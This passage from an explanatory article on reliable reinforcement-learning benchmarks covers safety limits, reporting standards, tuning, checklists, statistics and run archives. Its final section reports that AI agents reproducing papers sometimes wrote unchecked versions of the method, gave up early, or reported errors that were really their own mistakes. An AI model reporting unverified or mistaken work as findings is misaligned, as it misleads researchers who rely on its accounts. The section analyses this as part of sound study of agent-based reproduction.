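Some safety differences are too large for these problems to matter. On the six speed-limit tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than plain PPO and 45% less return. On the humanoid task in CRAX, PPO's average cost was 1,153, while most of the constrained methods stayed below 30. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods removed at least 97% of PPO's excess cost. These results come from different teams and programs, and all support the claim that training with a limit makes agents much safer on these tasks than training without one. They are much less useful for choosing between two methods that both use a limit.

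Whether a method meets a safety requirement may also matter more than its rank. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a threshold below which lowering the cost further doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. The fifth-ranked method may meet that threshold just as the first does.

Checking a policy against a fixed limit can also take less testing than ranking two methods. If a policy gets through 300 independent episodes without a failure, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 episodes per method, nearly eight times as many. The test is strict, because a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes would still be rejected about a quarter of the time. The result applies only to the policy and conditions tested, so a new training run of the same method would need its own 300 episodes.

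A safety limit is useful only together with a minimum return, because an agent can often stay safe by achieving nothing. On the hardest version of the six-legged walking task, PPOLag, PID Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CRPO all stayed well within the cost limit but each had an average return of 0.0.

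## Reporting standards that would make comparisons hold up

Kaiser and colleagues stated in their SimPLe paper that they had tuned Rainbow on Pong for a million steps, but the test lasted 100,000. Readers could therefore see the mismatch before anyone reran the comparison. Most other causes of changed rankings would be as easy to spot if papers included a few more facts.

### What to report

| Cause of a changed ranking | What to report | What readers can then check |
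|---|---|---|
| Too few runs, or lucky ones | Every run's score, with an interval for the difference | Whether chance could explain the lead |
| Scores taken from the tuning runs | Separate seeds for tuning and testing | Whether the settings work on new seeds |
| A weak baseline | Search ranges and number of trials for each algorithm | Whether both algorithms got the same effort |
| Different programs or task versions | Exact versions of the code, libraries and environment | Whether both algorithms had the same details |
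| A favourable choice of tasks | A task list fixed before testing | Whether any results are missing |
| Learning curves that cross | Scores at several training lengths | Whether the order depends on when training stops |

A list of each run's score can show that two runs out of ten failed completely, which an average with a margin of error can't. It also saves other researchers from having to ask for the data, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The list takes little space, since five algorithms with ten runs on each of 26 games produce only 1,300 scores.

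Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning hyperparameters on several seeds and testing on others, because the tuned settings can do far worse on new seeds. Papers should also list the tuning seeds so that later researchers don't accidentally test the algorithm on them and give it an unfair advantage.

Readers also need to know the range of values searched for each hyperparameter. In their guide to experiment design, Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to check whether the best setting lies at the edge of its range. If the baseline's best learning rate is the smallest one tried, a smaller one might do better, so the search should continue.

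Version numbers matter because implementations of the same algorithm can behave differently, as differential testing showed for PPO. Castro would also have papers report the discount factor. Researchers may train algorithms with different discount factors, but they have to score them all with the same one.

Researchers can publish a dated list of tasks before the test runs start. They then can't quietly drop tasks on which their algorithm did badly, although they can still pick tasks they expect to suit it. Castro also recommends tuning algorithms on one set of games and comparing them on another, a practice that has become less common.

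Researchers can report scores at several training lengths with almost no extra work, because a long run passes through the shorter lengths. Measuring length in steps is safer than measuring it in episodes. Patterson and colleagues imagine one agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring a maze in its first episode and another that reaches the goal in 100 steps. If the researcher counts episodes, the first agent may seem to learn much faster, even though it has had about 100 times as much experience.

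A paper can report all of this and still make an unfair comparison, for example by using 50 tuning trials for the new algorithm and one for the baseline. But readers can then see the imbalance and discount the new algorithm's lead.

### A minimal report for two algorithms

Suppose researchers compare a new algorithm A with a baseline B on one task. All the details and numbers here are invented.

| Item | Entry |
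|---|---|
| Claim, fixed before testing | A scores higher than B on Hopper after 1 million steps |
| Code | Public repository, with the versions of the code, libraries and simulator, and the commands used |
| Tuning | 40 random settings per algorithm from listed ranges, three runs each of 1 million steps (seeds 0 to 2) |
| Chosen settings | Listed for both algorithms, none at the edge of its range |
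| Testing | Ten new runs per algorithm (seeds 100 to 109), none left out |
| Score | Average normalised return of the current policy over 100 episodes |

The results list every run in the order of the seeds. The intervals come from Welch's method.

| Steps | Scores of A | Scores of B | Averages | A − B, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 28, 35, 31, 40, 26, 33, 37, 29, 34, 37 | 36, 41, 33, 45, 38, 42, 35, 39, 44, 37 | 33 and 39 | −6 (−10 to −2) |
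| 1 million | 62, 71, 58, 75, 66, 69, 73, 60, 68, 78 | 55, 63, 59, 70, 52, 66, 61, 57, 64, 53 | 68 and 60 | 8 (2 to 14) |

The results support the claim, but only for long training on Hopper. B is ahead after 100,000 steps, so it would be wrong to say that A learns faster. B's early lead is weaker evidence than A's later one, because the researchers tuned both algorithms for million-step training, and other settings might suit short training better.

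Researchers who have enough compute to tune an algorithm usually have enough to test it properly. Tuning takes 240 of the 260 runs, so doubling the 20 test runs would add only 8% to the total and make the intervals about 30% narrower.

### One setting for all tasks

Tuning becomes much more expensive when researchers repeat it for every task. Patterson and colleagues avoid part of this cost with their Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark, which gives each algorithm a single setting for all tasks. It has four steps:

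1. Run every setting of every algorithm on every task a few times. Three runs were enough in their main test.
2. Convert each return into the share of all runs on that task, by any algorithm with any setting, that scored lower. A return that beats 900 of 1,200 runs becomes 0.75.
3. Average these scores over the tasks, and keep each algorithm's best setting.
4. Run the chosen setting many more times on every task, for example 100 times, and report the new scores.

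With six tasks and three runs, the choice of a setting rests on 18 scores instead of three, so luck matters less.

The procedure also took less computing time than the usual one. For the four algorithms and six small tasks in the simulated papers, Patterson and colleagues used about 660 processor-hours for tuning and 1,100 for the 250 final runs of each chosen setting. Tuning each algorithm separately for each task, with ten runs per setting, took about 2,200 processor-hours and still gave a wrong order in 14% of cases on average. The new procedure gave the same overall order every time.

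That comparison makes the new procedure look somewhat better than it is, because the 14% refers to rankings on single tasks, which are harder to get right than one ranking over six tasks together. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure gives less consistent results for single tasks.

The procedure also doesn't show how well an algorithm can do when tuned for a single task. DeepQ looked reliable on all six tasks when it had a separate setting for each. With the shared setting that had the best average across tasks, it did worse than random play on CliffWorld and Lunar Lander. Choosing settings by their worst task instead of their average led to very similar results.

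Whether this makes DeepQ a bad algorithm depends on the user. Someone with a single task and time to tune would learn more from the separate settings, but someone who wants an algorithm that works on a new task without tuning needs to know that DeepQ can fail completely. A paper that uses the shared setting should therefore print each task's score next to the average.

The converted scores also depend on which algorithms and settings were included, so a score of 0.75 in one study doesn't mean the same as 0.75 in another.

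### Checklists and their effect

Conferences have tried to improve reporting through their submission rules. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a compulsory checklist, on which authors had to answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about their experiments, including hyperparameter ranges, error bars and how they ran them. Under a new policy, it also expected code with accepted papers but didn't require it, and it started a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers.

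Pineau and colleagues report that authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so about a quarter probably contained experiments whose authors saw no need for error bars. Just 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper.

The answers were also not always reliable. When authors said they had provided code, reviewers confirmed it for 71.5% of submissions, though some reviewers may have missed code that was there. A similar checklist for language-processing conferences had the same weakness. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), authors had to state whether their paper contained each piece of information but didn't have to include it, and the conferences did not publish the completed checklists.

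The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% to about 75% in a year. But the share reached 67% at another conference, ICML, which only encouraged authors to submit code. Pineau and colleagues report no firm evidence that NeurIPS's reproducibility programme improved paper quality.

A much larger study, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), also found no clear effect from checklists. It used language models to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items: code, open datasets, dataset splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and the experimental setup. The share of empirical papers with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, but the improvement began before the checklists were introduced.

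Coakley and colleagues compared how fast the reporting of each item improved at each conference before and after the organisers introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of 35 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance. The exception was hardware, where reporting improved faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the yearly improvement in hardware reporting rose from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

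This test could easily miss a modest effect. It used only two years of ICML data from after the conference introduced its checklist, and some items had little room to improve, since 91% of papers already used open datasets by 2024.

Better documentation also doesn't mean rankings have become more reliable. None of the seven items covers the number of seeds, confidence intervals or how well the authors tuned the baseline. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they didn't rerun any. They multiplied the shares of papers with code and data by success rates from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, in which researchers fully or partly reproduced six of seven papers with code and data and five of 15 with data only. Six out of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 49% to 97%.

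No one seems to have made a comparable count of how often researchers follow the statistical advice that Agarwal and colleagues gave in 2021. Jordan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few researchers had adopted stricter and more compute-intensive practices, but their survey didn't measure this. Examples from recent papers suggest that researchers have taken up the interquartile mean and the bootstrap more readily than larger numbers of runs. Many 2026 papers on language models still use three to five seeds. *What Broke & Why* calculates how many seeds it needed and reports that, by that standard, most of its two-point gains were not defensible.

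### Is better benchmarking enough?

Jordan and colleagues doubt that most researchers can do enough runs for reliable benchmarks. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small standard tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, or 37 million runs in total, and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, and used the bootstrap to calculate 95% confidence intervals for each algorithm's overall score.

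When every task had equal weight, the intervals missed the true scores too often in studies with fewer than about 100 runs per combination, although in one figure the threshold is nearer 50. With the weights from a two-player game, the intervals were reliable with far fewer runs but too wide to separate the algorithms. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs per task unless it was far ahead.

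The threshold of 100 runs doesn't apply directly to a comparison of two algorithms. In this test, all eight intervals had to be correct at once, and Jordan and colleagues divided the permitted 5% error among 112 combinations of algorithm and task. The ends of each interval therefore depended on the few most extreme of 10,000 resamples, where the bootstrap is least accurate. An ordinary interval for the difference between two algorithms doesn't have to meet such a strict standard.

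They also argue that a benchmark can show which algorithm scored higher but not why, so it is little help to someone who has a new task or wants to improve the algorithm. They therefore want researchers to do more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of NeurIPS 2022, 35% of the reinforcement learning papers with experiments included at least one such experiment.

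Their example compares ways of exploring a small four-room maze with a minor reward nearby and a larger one further away. One method pays the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions, and another starts episodes in places it has seldom visited. They measured how good the learned policy was from every position in the maze, not just from the usual start. Unlike an ordinary benchmark score, this measurement showed that the restarts improved the policy over a larger part of the maze, about as much as starting each episode at a random position did.

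Such experiments can take a lot of compute. Jordan and colleagues ran each method 100 times, and Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each score to work out why PPO beat TRPO. But researchers can adapt the question to the compute they have. With only one run, they could save the agent partway through, train it briefly with a different exploration method, measure the change, and then restore the saved agent to try another method.

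Castro objects to overall rankings for a different reason, though he co-wrote the 2021 paper that recommends the interquartile mean. He compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and found that their order could change dramatically with the subset. He recommends analysing results game by game and looking for what is common to the games where an algorithm does well.

However, analyzing each game separately requires more runs. Castro used five per game, which is too few to detect most gaps of one standard deviation, and across 60 games a few differences will appear by chance. Patterns in such data are best treated as ideas to test on other games. An overall score is still useful to someone who must choose an algorithm before knowing the task.

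Both criticisms apply most strongly to tables that rank many similar algorithms in exact order. Benchmarks can still show, with a reasonable amount of computing, that one algorithm is far better than another on stated tasks. When benchmarks can't separate two algorithms, the choice between them often matters little on those tasks, and an experiment on how the algorithms work is a better use of the remaining computing time.

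### Making good comparisons cheaper

Researchers can avoid repeating many runs by sharing them. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public archive of nearly 25,000 training runs, which together lasted more than eight years. Each run comes with its full learning curve, hyperparameters, library versions, seed and the exact command that produced it.

One demonstration tested a change to how PPO's value network learns to estimate returns. The network learned only from observed rewards, instead of from a mixture of observed rewards and its own predictions. The ordinary PPO runs came from the archive, so only the new version was trained, using the same code with that part changed. Over three runs on each of 15 tasks, it did worse than ordinary PPO on the Atari games and about as well on the others.

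Comparing a new algorithm with archived baseline runs is much safer than copying a score from a paper, because the new runs can use exactly the same code and test rules. But the archive also preserves any bad settings the baseline had. And if the archived runs happened to be unlucky, every algorithm compared with them will look too good. Rerunning the baseline from time to time would reveal the bad luck, but researchers would have to retune it to discover the bad settings.

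A paired design gets more information from the same number of runs. Researchers give both algorithms the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. The variance of the average difference is then

2s²(1 − ρ) / n

where s is the spread of each algorithm's scores, n is the number of pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. If ρ is 0.5, pairing halves the number of runs needed. In the invented Hopper example, the correlation after a million steps is 0.29, and pairing narrows the interval for A's lead from 2.1–13.9 to 2.7–13.3.

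Pairing runs by seed often helps only a little in deep reinforcement learning, because once two agents choose different actions, the same random numbers no longer lead to the same situations. Pairing should help more when the seed also fixes something both agents keep facing, such as the layout of a level. It takes almost no extra effort, and some researchers already do it. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs all its comparisons by seed, with 24 pairs in one experiment, and keeps the training length and stopping rules identical.

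Fast simulators reduce the time each run takes. Tomilin and colleagues used one to train each method on eight safety tasks, with 20 seeds per task and 500 million steps per run. That is 80 billion steps per method, as many as in 1,600 Atari runs of the traditional 50 million steps.

A task that takes little compute is useful only if its results also hold on the tasks people care about. The two versions of Hopper show how easily a ranking can change when someone rebuilds a task in another simulator. Researchers could use fast simulators to rule out chance and poor tuning, then check the result with fewer runs on a slower task.

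### Who will do the reruns?

Volunteers and students have done much of the work of reproducing papers so far. In the NeurIPS 2019 challenge, participants from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers, many of them as a course project. Thousands of new papers appear each year, so AI agents are the obvious candidates to do more of this work.

*RECLAIM*, published in September 2026, tests four agents on 100 machine learning papers from NeurIPS 2025. Its creators chose one result from each paper in advance and set a tolerance and a computing budget. Each agent had one attempt per paper, and a separate language model graded the attempts from the logs.

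| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 12% |

Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, reproduced 15% of the papers without code. An attempt cost about $12 on average, so agents are a cheap way to screen papers even at these success rates. The rates don't measure what the best current models can do, because Claude, GPT and Gemini were left out to save money.

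An agent's failure is weak evidence against a paper, since agents fail for many reasons unrelated to the paper. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In other attempts, it ran the wrong experiment or gave up before producing a result. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most didn't fail for lack of computing time.

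In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment and got a result outside the tolerance. Even these results don't show that the paper was wrong. Nobody had reproduced the same papers by hand on the same computers, so the cause could be a mistake by the agent, a different seed, different hardware or an error in the paper.

An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence that the paper is wrong. Suppose 80% of papers are right, and an agent reproduces half of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It then succeeds on 41% of all papers, the same rate as the strongest agent with full materials. A failure lowers the chance that a paper is right only from 80% to 68%, while a success raises it to 98%.

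Even a successful reproduction may not confirm a ranking. *RECLAIM* tests whether an agent can reproduce one number from each paper, usually the new method's score. An agent could match that number even if the paper's baseline was badly tuned. To test the ranking, the agent would have to run both algorithms and search for better baseline settings, as van Hasselt and colleagues did for Rainbow.

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, August 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. They fully reproduced 266. For 23% of the papers, an agent's results contradicted or called into question at least one claim. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Missing materials and tests on too small a scale left many other cases undecided.

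People are still needed to settle such conflicts. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) found that, in quantitative social science, people with AI assistance judged reproducibility better than AI-led teams but no better than people working alone. The instructions for the ICML event, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required every agent to log its work as it went and publish the log. People could then check the errors the agents reported, and some turned out to be mistakes in the reruns.
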